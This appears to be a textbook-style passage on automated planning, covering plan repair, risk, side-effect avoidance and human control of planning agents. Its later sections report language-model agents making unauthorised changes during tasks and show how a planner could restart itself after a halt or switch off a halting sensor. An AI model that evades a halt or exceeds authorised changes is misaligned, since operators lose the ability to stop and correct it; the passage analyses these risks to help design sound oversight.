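A true kernel shows that the rest of the plan will work, but not that it is still the best plan. If somebody opened a direct door from the Store to the Office just after the robot picked up the parcel, kernel 2 would still be true and PLANEX would still send the robot through the Lab.

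### Storing plans for other objects

A plan for one parcel and one pair of rooms is rarely worth keeping, so Fikes, Hart and Nilsson generalised plans before storing them. Replacing each object with a variable isn't enough, because some objects may have to stay as they are, and an object that appears twice could sometimes be two different objects. In one example, the robot goes from room R1 to room R2 and pushes a box back into R1, although the preconditions don't require it to return to the room where it started.

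Their program therefore gives each occurrence of an object in the table's first column its own variable. It then redoes the proof of every precondition and merges two variables only when a proof requires it. The stored plan takes the robot from any room to an adjacent one, where it pushes a box into any third room next door. (The rules that Moose learns come from the same two operations, regression and replacing objects with variables. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a recent blog post that borrows the 1972 paper's title, credits that paper with both.)

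Generalising a plan by replacing its specific objects with variables can introduce errors. For example, a plan might push box 1 to one place and box 2 to another. If a later task uses the same box for both variables, the stored plan implies that the box will end up in two places at once. The program prevents this by adding a condition that the first box stays where it was pushed only if the two boxes are different.

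The variables also help during execution. If the robot finds that the door from the second room to the third is locked, PLANEX may be able to reuse the first part of the plan with different rooms, going through a fourth room to reach the third.

Fikes and colleagues tested the stored plans on a series of five tasks. The plans reduced total time from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds on the second task, and from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds on the fourth, but saved only half a minute on the third. STRIPS couldn't solve the fifth task, which needed 11 actions, without the stored plans. The researchers had designed the series so that plans from earlier tasks would be useful in later ones, so an arbitrary set of tasks would probably benefit less. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed extending the tables into a general robot-programming language in which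 actions could run concurrently.

### Starting again or repairing the old plan

When a plan fails, the agent can plan from the current state as if the old plan had never existed, or it can change the old plan as little as possible. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argue that similarity to the old plan is valuable in itself. The usual measure of the difference between two plans, which comes from their work, counts the actions that appear in one but not the other:

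D(π,π′) = |π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|

Repeated actions count separately, and order doesn't matter. Suppose the courier intends to take the short way, but somebody moves the parcel to the Hall before it starts. Here are three valid new plans:

| New plan | Actions | Distance from the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parcel from the Hall and continue through the Garage | 5 | 7 |
| Fetch the parcel from the Hall and go back through the Store and the Lab | 6 | 4 |
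| Carry the parcel back to the Store, put it down and run the whole old plan | 8 | 4 |

A planner that starts again returns the first plan. If people in the Lab have already moved their equipment out of the way, the second plan may be better, even though it is longer. The third plan is absurd, but it scores as highly as the second on the measure because it keeps every action of the old plan. A repair program therefore needs to consider cost as well.

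Fox and colleagues compared replanning from scratch with a repair method based on LPG, a planner that can start from an existing plan. They found that repair preserved more of the old plan and could also be faster. However, according to *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020), that system could only handle changes to the initial state, as if the world had changed between planning and acting. Goldman and colleagues extended it to handle disturbances during execution and compared it with their own program, SHOPFIXER. On over 700 problems in three benchmark domains, repair again took less computation than replanning and changed less of the plan.

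SHOPFIXER repairs hierarchical plans. For each precondition, it records which action made it true, much like the cells of a triangle table. Suppose the courier is following the procedure that avoids the Lab, and has reached the Hall when somebody moves the parcel from its gripper to the Garage. SHOPFIXER would look for the first later step that needs holding(p), which is drop(p,Office). It would then go up one level to the task that contains this step, deliver(p,Office), and plan that task again from the current state. The new steps are to drive to the Garage, pick up the parcel, drive to the Office and drop it. With conditional effects, SHOPFIXER can wrongly flag a sound step as broken, which wastes some work but doesn't make the repaired plan invalid.

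These results are a good reason to try repair first, although both groups tested repair methods they had developed themselves. In the worst case, modifying a plan is no easier than making a new one. Keeping the new plan similar to the old one may also be the wrong goal. If the Office expects its parcel by noon, a completely different plan that meets the deadline is better than a similar one that misses it. For this reason, other researchers have argued that a new plan should respect the agent's commitments rather than keep its old actions.

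### Planning as if nothing will go wrong

So far each action has had one expected result, and anything else has been a surprise. Often the modeller knows in advance what could go wrong and roughly how likely it is. A planner can still ignore this by *determinising* the model, which means replacing it with one where every action has a single outcome. It then plans as usual and replans whenever something else happens.

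FF-Replan, a planner by Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan, does this using FF. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action. Another turns each outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose which outcome occurs. In the first competition for probabilistic planners, in 2004, FF-Replan outperformed planners that reasoned about probabilities.

Ignoring the risk of failure works well when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the courier's wheels slip on the ramp from the Lab to the Office 30 per cent of the time, leaving the robot in the Lab. The robot tries again until it succeeds, which takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average, so the delivery takes an average of 4.43 actions. The long way takes 5, so ignoring the risk led to the right choice.

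Now suppose that instead of slipping, the robot tips over on the ramp 10 per cent of the time and can't get up again. The most likely outcome is still a successful climb, so FF-Replan chooses the short way and fails in one delivery out of ten. Replanning can't help, because no plan reaches the goal once the robot has tipped over. The version that can choose its outcomes makes the same mistake, since it chooses a successful climb. The long way always works and takes only one more action.

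In 2007, Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux analysed this weakness and pointed out that replanning does worse than probabilistic planning only on certain tasks, particularly those with dead ends that a different choice of action would have avoided. In their best-known example, a car may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road. The direct road has no spare tyres, while a longer one has a spare at every stop. If the chance of a flat is one half on each stretch and the direct road has six stretches, the car has to get through the first five without a flat, which happens only once in 32 attempts. It always arrives if it takes the longer road. Little and Thiébaux argued that FF-Replan succeeded partly because many competition tasks had no such dead ends.

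### Policies for every outcome

To avoid the ramp, a planner has to consider what could happen there before the robot sets off. It can do this by computing a *policy*, which gives an action for every state the robot might reach. Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the job from state s, C(s,a) the cost of action a, and T(s,a,s′) the probability that it leads to s′. Then:

V(s) = minₐ [C(s,a) + Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)]

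With a true dead end, the cost of failure is infinite and the courier should never use the ramp. In a real building, somebody would probably pick the robot up and deliver the parcel by hand. Let D be the cost of that rescue, measured in actions. From the Lab with the parcel, the two choices cost:

- **Climb the ramp:** one action, then a 90 per cent chance of needing one more to drop the parcel and a 10 per cent chance of a rescue. The total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × D = 1.9 + 0.1D.
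- **Turn back:** one action to reach the Store and four more for the long way, which makes 5.

From the Store with the parcel, going through the Lab and up the ramp costs 2.9 + 0.1D, and the long way costs 4. The best policy therefore depends on D:

| Cost of a rescue | From the Store | From the Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 11 | Drive to the Lab | Climb the ramp |
| Between 11 and 31 | Drive to the Hall | Climb the ramp |
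| More than 31 | Drive to the Hall | Turn back |

In the middle row, the robot should avoid the Lab, but if it ends up there by mistake, it should take the risk. A fixed list of actions can't cover that case, because the plan never takes the robot into the Lab.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, note that solving such a problem takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that this number is often exponential in the number of variables. They also point out that replanning can be dangerous even when a new plan exists. In their example, a robot on a pavement slides into the road with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If its model leaves out sliding, the robot has no plan ready for the road and must stop there to make one.

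Their compromise is to use the full model only where the robot has a substantial chance of reaching a state that is unsafe for replanning. A person specifies the unsafe states, and the planner solves small samples of the problem to estimate how likely the robot is to reach one from elsewhere. Where the probability is at least 25 per cent, the planner considers every outcome, and everywhere else it considers only the most likely one. In tests on electric-car charging, a racetrack and sailing, this greatly reduced replanning in unsafe states without noticeably increasing the running time. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because at 25 per cent the planner would ignore the courier's 10 per cent chance of tipping over, however expensive the rescue.

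Durations can be as uncertain as outcomes. If a person takes between two and six minutes to unlock a door, a plan that sends the robot through after exactly three minutes will sometimes fail, while one that has the robot wait until the door opens won't. Umbrico presents a system, EPSL, that accounts for this uncertainty both when it builds a timeline and when it carries one out. He tested it in manufacturing, including assembly work that a robot shares with a person, whose pace the planner can't control.

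### Remote Agent and later space missions

Space missions were an early use of timeline planning, partly because a distant spacecraft can't wait for instructions from Earth. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a time. The program had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis system that used sensor readings to identify failed components.

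On the second day, the executive failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule, and controllers suspended the experiment. The plan was fine, and the fault was in the executive, which ran several tasks at once. One task checked whether an event had happened and, since it hadn't, prepared to wait for it. The event happened between the check and the wait, so the task missed the signal. The executive was then deadlocked, with tasks waiting for each other indefinitely. The programmers had left out a lock that would have made the check and the wait a single, uninterruptible step.

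Two years before, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center led by Klaus Havelund had examined part of the executive with SPIN, a program that explores every order in which parallel steps can occur. They found five errors, one of which followed the same pattern as the later deadlock. The developers fixed that one, but the flight error was in a part of the code that the analysis hadn't covered. Ordinary testing had also missed it because it depended on very unlikely timing. The controllers judged the error unlikely to recur and ran a shorter version of the experiment a few days later without changing the code. Remote Agent then completed its remaining objectives, including handling a simulated thruster failure.

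None of the methods in this section would have prevented the deadlock. PLANEX can use its kernels to detect that the plan no longer fits the world, but only while the program that tests them is running. A separate timer could have signalled that the executive had stopped responding. The episode also suggests that when verification finds an error in one module, developers should search the rest of the code for the same pattern.

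In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres, using waypoints that Anthropic's Claude, a language model, had chosen from orbital images and terrain slope data. Before the drives, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover. The rover's own software avoids obstacles, so the waypoints don't need to account for every rock. Both drives succeeded, but two are too few to estimate how often such plans would fail or how well the rover would recover.

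## Avoiding side effects the goal does not mention

A plan can do damage even if the domain model is accurate, the planner has no bugs and every action works. The goal in(p,Office) fixes one atom of the final state, and the planner may change any other atom if that makes the plan shorter. An optimal planner therefore saves one action by sending the courier through the Lab, which makes the Lab dirty.

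An avoid condition or a soft goal can protect the Lab only if somebody thinks of the Lab before the robot sets off. The methods below are meant to reduce how much a user has to anticipate.

### Standing rules about harm

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed safety rules that a user could write once and apply to every later task. They describe a robot that repairs a pothole but leaves its steamroller on the highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They define two kinds of rule:

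- dont-disturb(C): whatever instances of C are true at the start must stay true after every action.
- restore(C): whatever instances of C are true at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise.

For the courier, the single rule dont-disturb(clean(x)) covers every room. It requires the robot to keep the Lab clean but places no requirement on the other four rooms, because they start dirty. A rule that every room must always be clean would be impossible to satisfy, since four rooms are dirty before the robot moves. Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

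Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each rule. If they might conflict, it has four possible responses:

| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Driving into the Hall makes it "not clean", which it already was |
| Confront | The effect has a condition that the planner can make false | If only muddy wheels leave dirt, wash the wheels first |
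| Evade | The rule allows an alternative | If the rule is "on disk or on tape", copy the file to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | None of the others works | Leave out move(Store,Lab) and look for another route |

In the original courier task, the planner has to reject the move into the Lab, so it returns the five-action plan. The comparison itself takes little computation. Rejecting an action can speed up the search by ruling out branches, or slow it down by making the planner look much deeper for a safe plan.

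An agent puts a dont-disturb rule ahead of the user's goal, and the goal ahead of a restore rule. If someone locks the Garage, a courier with a dont-disturb rule refuses to deliver the parcel, while one with a restore rule delivers it through the Lab.

To satisfy restore rules, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds actions that clean up. If the courier has a mop, it goes through the Lab and mops it. Without a mop, the planner still chooses the Lab route, finds no way to clean up, and accepts the mess, although the long way would have avoided it. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this weakness. Reconsidering the first plan would fix it, but might mean searching every way of reaching the goal. The problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most messes in kitchens and software are easy to undo.

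### Penalising every change

Someone still has to write clean(x) in those rules. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. Its simplest method counts the atoms outside the goal whose truth values differ between the initial and final states, and looks for a plan with the lowest count.

They translate this into an ordinary cost-minimising task with the method that Keyder and Geffner developed for soft goals. A new action, end, requires the original goal and stops the robot from acting further. The planner must then account for each atom by using one of two bookkeeping actions. For clean(Lab), these are:

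```
(:action lab-unchanged
  :precondition (and (ended) (clean Lab))
  :effect (noted-lab))

(:action lab-changed
  :precondition (and (ended) (not (clean Lab)))
  :effect (and (noted-lab) (increase (total-cost) 1)))
```

The new goal requires a "noted" atom for every original atom outside the goal. The courier task has 16 such atoms (leaving out the links, which never change), so it gains 32 bookkeeping actions.

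In this translation, only changes cost anything, so the robot can drive any distance for free. Suppose we instead charge 1 for each ordinary action and w for each changed atom. The best candidates are:

| Plan | Actions | Changed atoms outside the goal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver through the Lab | 4 | at(Store), at(Office), in(p,Store), clean(Lab) | 4 + 4w |
| Deliver the long way | 5 | at(Store), at(Office), in(p,Store) | 5 + 3w |
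| Deliver through the Lab and drive back the same way | 6 | in(p,Store), clean(Lab) | 6 + 2w |
| Deliver the long way and drive back the same way | 8 | in(p,Store) | 8 + w |

The long way is better than the short way once w is more than 1, the amount each step adds to a plan's total. But driving back to the Store undoes two changes, so for any w between 1 and 2 the optimal plan is to go through the Lab in both directions. When w is above 2, the optimal plan keeps the Lab clean but still includes a return trip that the goal does not require.

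The modeller can prevent this by leaving the robot's position out of the count. The one-way plans then cost 4 + 2w and 5 + w, so the long way is the best plan whenever w is more than 1. But the modeller now has to decide which atoms to leave out, which is some of the work the method was meant to save.

Counting also penalizes improvements as if they were damage. If the robot mopped the Hall on its way past, it would receive the same penalty as for making the Lab dirty.

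### Protecting what others can do

A better reason to keep the Lab clean is that somebody needs it. Klassen and colleagues therefore define two kinds of harm to other agents, which may be people, robots or animals. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if another agent's existing way of reaching a goal no longer works.

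Suppose a chemist needs a clean Lab for an experiment. If the courier takes the short way and nobody can clean the Lab, she cannot reach her goal. If she can mop the floor herself, she can still reach it, but her plan to start immediately fails. A planner that protects her goal in the first case, or her plan in the second, chooses the long way. Protecting either one does not require sending the robot back to the Store.

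The main example in the paper is the Canadian wildlife domain, a grid where a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. The beaver can't reach the wood, and the raccoon has to take a different route from the one it had planned, so this plan blocks one goal but two existing plans.

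To protect existing plans, the compiler uses regression to work out when the remainder of each plan would still succeed, much as PLANEX does with its kernels. The planner incurs a penalty if none of these conditions holds at the end. Protecting goals is harder because there is no fixed plan to test. The compiled task saves a copy of the final state, has the planner look for a way for another agent to reach its goal from there, then returns to the copy and moves on to the next goal. The planner incurs a penalty for each goal it can't achieve. If the penalties equal the probabilities that each goal will come next, an optimal plan gives the next agent the best chance of reaching its goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that optimal plans for each compiled task correspond exactly to plans with the fewest, or least heavily weighted,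 side effects.

The experiments used the wildlife problem and adapted versions of three standard domains, in which aircraft, floor-painting robots or warehouse hoists can get in each other's way. Here are the totals for the ten distinct problems:

| What the planner minimised | Atoms changed | Existing plans blocked (of 52) | Goals blocked (of 27) | Planning time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
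| Ordinary plan cost | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Changed atoms | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6–20 s |
| Blocked plans | – | 11 | – | 5–10 s |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 14–97 s |

Reducing the number of changed atoms did little to help the other agents. In the wildlife problem, it left all three animals' goals blocked. In one floor-painting problem, it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan did not block. Protecting the other agents' plans or goals directly worked much better, but Klassen and colleagues tested only a few problems and chose domains where agents could interfere with each other significantly.

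The running times are a serious obstacle. Compilation took up to 18 seconds more, and all these problems are small. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one storage problem by adding irrelevant duplicates, the time needed to minimise changed atoms rose from 7 to 164 seconds. (The times for blocked goals come from a different planner, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

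### What learned models change

Someone who writes a domain model by hand usually has the goal in mind and leaves out whatever the task doesn't need. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that learned models will be less closely tied to the goal, so the goal will leave out more of what the user wants. A user who didn't write the model may not know that it has a predicate for cleanliness, or may misjudge what a predicate means, such as how little an object must be to count as "small". They may never have considered what happens when the robot enters a room, as they would have if they had written the move schema. People who type their requests in ordinary language may also expect the system to add common-sense conditions, as a colleague would.

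Learned models could also help. A handwritten courier model might have no atoms for cleanliness, while one learned from rich data might cover dirt, noise and open doors. The planner could then predict changes that the user never considered, and the methods above could count them. But the learner has to record effects that no current task needs. SIFT's courier model has no predicate for cleanliness, so these methods couldn't use it to protect the Lab. Plans made with SAM's first model avoided the Lab only by accident.

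The argument that users will specify less is convincing. It is less certain that a rich vocabulary would help, because none of these experiments used a learned model. With a larger vocabulary, there are also more trivial changes to count, and the storage problem suggests that irrelevant detail could make planning very slow.

### Learning from people which changes matter

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the user. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that starts by "locking" every feature the user might care about. If a plan can reach the goal without changing any locked feature, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the user which features it may change and plans again. With clean(Lab) locked, the courier takes the long way without asking,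 and it needs to ask about the Lab only if the long way is closed.

This method requires a list of features to lock. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider agents whose models omit the harm. In their simulations, one agent pushes a box across a floor and can dirty a rug, and another drives through puddles and may splash pedestrians. The agent collects feedback, trains a statistical model to predict how bad each action is in each state, and plans again with these predictions as penalties.

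The original task still has priority, so a setting called *slack* limits how much worse the agent may do at it to avoid harm. To find the least slack that avoids all known harm, the agent solves the task with every action available, solves it again without the harmful ones, and takes the difference in cost. For the courier, this is 5 − 4 = 1. If no harmless plan exists, the user has to choose the slack.

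The kind of feedback affects what the agent learns:

| Feedback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions | It is hard to judge an action out of context |
| Correction | A person watches, stops the agent and gives it a better action | The agent assumes that every other action there is harmful |
| Demonstration | A person does the whole task | The agent learns nothing about states the person never visits |
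| Exploration | The agent tries actions in a simulator | A designer has to specify the penalties |

Corrections needed relatively few examples. When the agent asked for approval and every harmful action was rejected, even mildly harmful ones, the harm was greatly reduced after 500 queries, though that is a lot for a 15-by-15 grid. This method did worse when every route caused some harm, because the agent couldn't tell mild harm from severe harm. More demonstrations didn't always help.

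All the methods performed worse when the agent's state left out the floor surface or the puddles. A person might approve of pushing the box on bare floor but object to pushing it on the rug, and the agent could not tell the two situations apart. Changing the surroundings, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call *environment shaping*, may be easier in such cases. For the courier, someone could put down a mat in the Lab. The robot would need no new predicates, but a person would have to notice the problem first.

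### Unauthorised changes by language-model agents

Language-model agents can also do damage while completing a task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and notes that users may overlook the damage because the task appears to have gone well. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a related problem using 201 tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal condition and a separate list of changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage is allowed to send the reply but not to comment on the linked internal ticket. A program replays the agent's changes and flags any that aren't on the list.

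Keeping the two lists separate would also solve the courier's return-trip problem. The user could authorise changes to the robot's and the parcel's positions without adding either position to the goal, so the robot would not need to drive back.

Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever happens. Without those requests, the figure is 4.1 per cent. On the ambiguous requests, the models made changes without asking 38.8 per cent of the time, despite instructions to ask.

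The task completion rate is a poor guide to this kind of safety. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. The benchmark also records whether anyone outside the workspace could see an unauthorised change, which happened in 7.6 per cent of all runs. It doesn't measure how much harm a change did, so a message to the wrong customer counts the same whether it reveals a secret or only causes confusion.

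### Whose interests count

Somebody has to decide which goals the planner should protect. A courier that protects the chemist's experiment by driving through the Hall may get in the way of a cleaner whose goals nobody listed. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting some goals could lead a robot to disrupt others more. They also warn that the same techniques could help someone find plans that deliberately restrict what other people can do.

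A robot that preserves only its own future options can still limit what others can do. In an example from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where it can still reach the object but shorter agents can't. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues train agents whose reward includes the future rewards they expect others to receive. A designer can make the agents' behaviour anything from self-centred to selfless by changing the weight on others' rewards. The designer still has to choose that weight and decide which others to include.

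The planning methods check only what another agent can do after the courier has finished, so they can miss harm done while it is working. If the courier makes the Lab dirty and then mops it, they detect no harm, even if the chemist was in the middle of her experiment.

Some side effects change what people know rather than the physical world. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may leave everything intact and within reach, but its owner no longer knows where anything is. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extend an existing reinforcement-learning method to avoid some of these effects in certain cases, and describe the general problem as an important challenge. The courier can have this kind of side effect on either route, because whoever left the parcel in the Store may return and not know where it went. The courier model has no atoms for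 what people know, so a planner using it can't account for this.

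## Stopping, redirecting and questioning a planning agent

Side-effect penalties cover only the changes that a model can represent, so people will sometimes need to intervene. Because a planner works from files that people can read and edit, they can give the agent a different goal, remove an action, require permission for an action, or ask why the agent chose one plan over another.

### Changing the goal or the actions

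Suppose the courier is in the Lab with the parcel when the Office cancels its order. The operator replaces the goal in(p,Office) with in(p,Store), and the planner returns move(Lab,Store), drop(p,Store). The old goal no longer affects the plan, because the planner starts from the current state and the new goal. A reinforcement learner that had practised only deliveries to the Office would need more training before it could deliver to the Store.

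The operator can keep the robot out of the Lab by deleting the ground actions move(Store,Lab) and move(Office,Lab). The planner then returns the five-action plan. Deleting only move(Store,Lab) would give the same plan in this case, but a robot starting in the Office could still enter the Lab by the other door. With a hierarchical planner, people can also rewrite the approved methods.

A permission is more flexible than a ban. The modeller adds two preconditions to move, one for the destination and one that the next example needs:

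```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?y - room)
  :precondition (and (enabled) (may-enter ?y)
                     (at ?x) (link ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?y) (not (at ?x)) (not (clean ?y))))
```

While may-enter(Lab) is false, the planner has to find a route that avoids the Lab. When the chemist finishes her experiment, she sets the atom to true, and the next plan can go through the Lab. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar precondition that is true only during a set period, so the permission expires by itself. If someone locks the Garage while the Lab is off limits, the planner reports that no plan exists, and a person can decide whether delivering the parcel is worth dirtying the floor.

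### Halting the courier

Suppose enabled is a precondition of pick and drop as well as move, and no schema changes it. An operator halts the robot by making the atom false. Regression puts enabled in all of PLANEX's kernels except the goal itself, so PLANEX finds no true kernel and calls the planner for a new plan. No action is applicable, so the planner examines only the current state and reports failure.

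The precondition works only if the executor checks it before each action. For a long drive, it should be an "over all" condition, and the robot needs a controller that can stop safely between rooms.

This model also gives the planner no reason to avoid being halted. The atom `enabled` is true at the start and no action affects it, so it is true in every state the planner predicts.

That changes if somebody adds a schema so that the robot can recover after a power cut:

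```
(:action restart
  :parameters (?x - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?x) (panel ?x))
  :effect (enabled))
```

If the control panel is in the Store and the operator halts the robot there, the planner returns restart(Store), pick(p,Store), move(Store,Lab), move(Lab,Office), drop(p,Office). It includes restart, like pick, because the action adds an atom that later actions need. The planner doesn't have to value its own survival or object to the operator to do this. If the operator halts the robot in the Lab instead, there is no plan, because the halted robot can't move to the panel, so testing only in the Lab would not reveal the problem.

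A planner can also prevent a halt. Suppose a sensor in the Lab makes `enabled` false when the robot enters, and the model includes an action that switches the sensor off from the Store. If the Garage is locked, every valid plan includes that action before the robot enters the Lab.

Only people, or a separate program acting for them, should be able to change permission atoms. No schema available to the planner should make one true, and none should disable whatever makes it false. A program can check the first requirement by scanning the schemas' add effects. The second needs more thought, because `enabled` doesn't appear in the action that switches off the sensor.

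If a schema for asking the supervisor's permission has `enabled` as an effect, the planner will predict that she always agrees. It is safer for the plan to end with the request and for the robot to plan again once she has answered.

The rule covers only the routes in the model. Suppose a halted robot can still reboot its computer, and rebooting resets enabled to true, but the schema for rebooting omits this effect. The planner won't plan a reboot to escape a halt, but a routine reboot could end one by accident. If a learning algorithm such as SAM is then given a trace of that reboot, it will correctly add enabled to the action's effects, and the planner can then plan a reboot specifically to end a halt. Operators therefore need to repeat the scan whenever the model changes, and to have a physical switch that none of the robot's actions can affect.

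Learning can also affect whether actions have `enabled` as a precondition. If `enabled` was true in every training trace, SAM keeps it as a precondition of every action. An optimistic model leaves it out until an action fails because of a halt.

### Asking why

An operator may want to question a plan before changing it. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was why the plan used an action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action rather than another at some point in the plan. About 90 per cent of the questions were *contrastive*, meaning that they compared the plan with an alternative. These participants knew the model well, whereas users in a project to automate drilling began with more general questions about the model and asked about particular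 actions only once they trusted the model.

A planner can answer a contrastive question by planning again with the alternative as a constraint. If the user asks, "Why does the robot go through the Lab?", the software forbids moves into the Lab and displays both plans. The alternative takes one more action and leaves the Lab clean. The user may accept the original plan, or realise that the goal should have included clean(Lab).

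To answer "Why doesn't the robot do X?", the software gives X an extra effect, an atom that records its use, and adds that atom to the goal, so the new plan must include X. This can produce silly answers. If the user asks why the robot doesn't put the parcel down in the Lab, in the new plan the robot puts it down there, picks it up again and carries on.

Krarup and colleagues found the same problem in a warehouse example. When they required a robot to prepare a certain shelf, it did so but never used the shelf, and the plan's duration rose from 20 to 23 units. They then required the shelf to contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, which took 29 units, a robot puts a pallet on the shelf and immediately picks it up again.

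Krarup and colleagues also generated 840 random questions to measure the computing time. Answering a question typically took less than four seconds longer than the original planning, but the planner failed to answer 86 questions within its time limit, usually three minutes. It failed to answer 30 of the 120 questions that forbade an action. It didn't prove any of those 30 tasks unsolvable, so a user couldn't tell whether the action was essential or the search had run out of time. In some of the harder tasks, the constrained plan produced to answer a question was better than the original. They also report a second user study, in which people quickly arrived at the plans they wanted by asking a variety of questions.

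### When the user has a different model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a correction to the user's model, whereas replanning doesn't directly show users which of their beliefs is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows none of this and expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put the block down, but the robot's plan also includes a tuck action.

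The software starts with the user's model and changes one item at a time to match the robot's, looking for the fewest changes that make the robot's plan optimal. Here it only needs to add that moving requires a tucked arm. But that explanation stops working if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, because they will then expect a separate crouch action. A longer explanation avoids this by telling the user that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. The plan then remains optimal whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

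In tests on block stacking with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough to explain a plan. Finding them can be slow, because the software has to check whether the plan is optimal in each model it considers. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Several explanations may tie for smallest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users don't find them equally valuable.

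Model reconciliation explains why a plan is a good way to reach the goal, so it may leave out a fact that would have made the user change the goal. For example, if the user doesn't know that the courier's wheels are dirty, the four-action plan is still optimal in both the user's model and the robot's. The smallest explanation is therefore empty, and the user never learns what will happen to the Lab.

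The method also assumes that the software has the user's model in PDDL and that the user can plan as well as the software. The 2017 paper restricts explanations to changes that match the robot's model, and notes that without this restriction a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model.

In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a simulated search-and-rescue robot whose map differed from its commander's. In the first study, 22 people explained the robot's plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most gave every difference, but when the instructions asked for as little information as possible, they mostly gave the smallest sufficient set. In the second, 27 people judged whether plans were optimal, and most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly. They asked for one about a third of the time even when the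 plan was the best on their own map, so a plan that matches someone's beliefs isn't necessarily obvious to them.

A robot can avoid explanations by doing what people expect, but this raised the cost of its plans. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5, while plans that were optimal on the commander's map averaged 16, although the two averages come from different sets of maps. Most participants said their trust in the robot had increased. All the plans were workable, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people catch a plan that would fail.

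### Goals based on a misunderstanding

A user with a mistaken model can write the wrong objective. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user mixes up which is which, so any reward that seems right to the user favours the unsafe switch.

This example depends on attaching rewards to the switches, since the agent can't act after reaching an end state. One advantage of stating goals as conditions on the final state is that a goal requiring the safe state would work whichever switch leads there. But such a goal doesn't help when the user leaves something out because they believe it can't happen, like the courier making the Lab dirty.

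Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm treats the stated reward as evidence of what the user expected. It finds the states that the best policies in the *user's* model never visit and the states they always visit. The agent then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids the first group and visits the second. If it can't find one, it asks the user about particular states.

In the courier user's model, the best plan goes through the Lab and leaves it clean, but the real robot can't go through the Lab without making it dirty. The long way skips the Lab and goes through the Hall and the Garage, which the user didn't expect. The robot can therefore ask whether it has to avoid those rooms and whether it has to visit the Lab. If the user answers no to every question, the robot takes the long way, and the Lab stays clean even though nobody mentioned keeping it clean.

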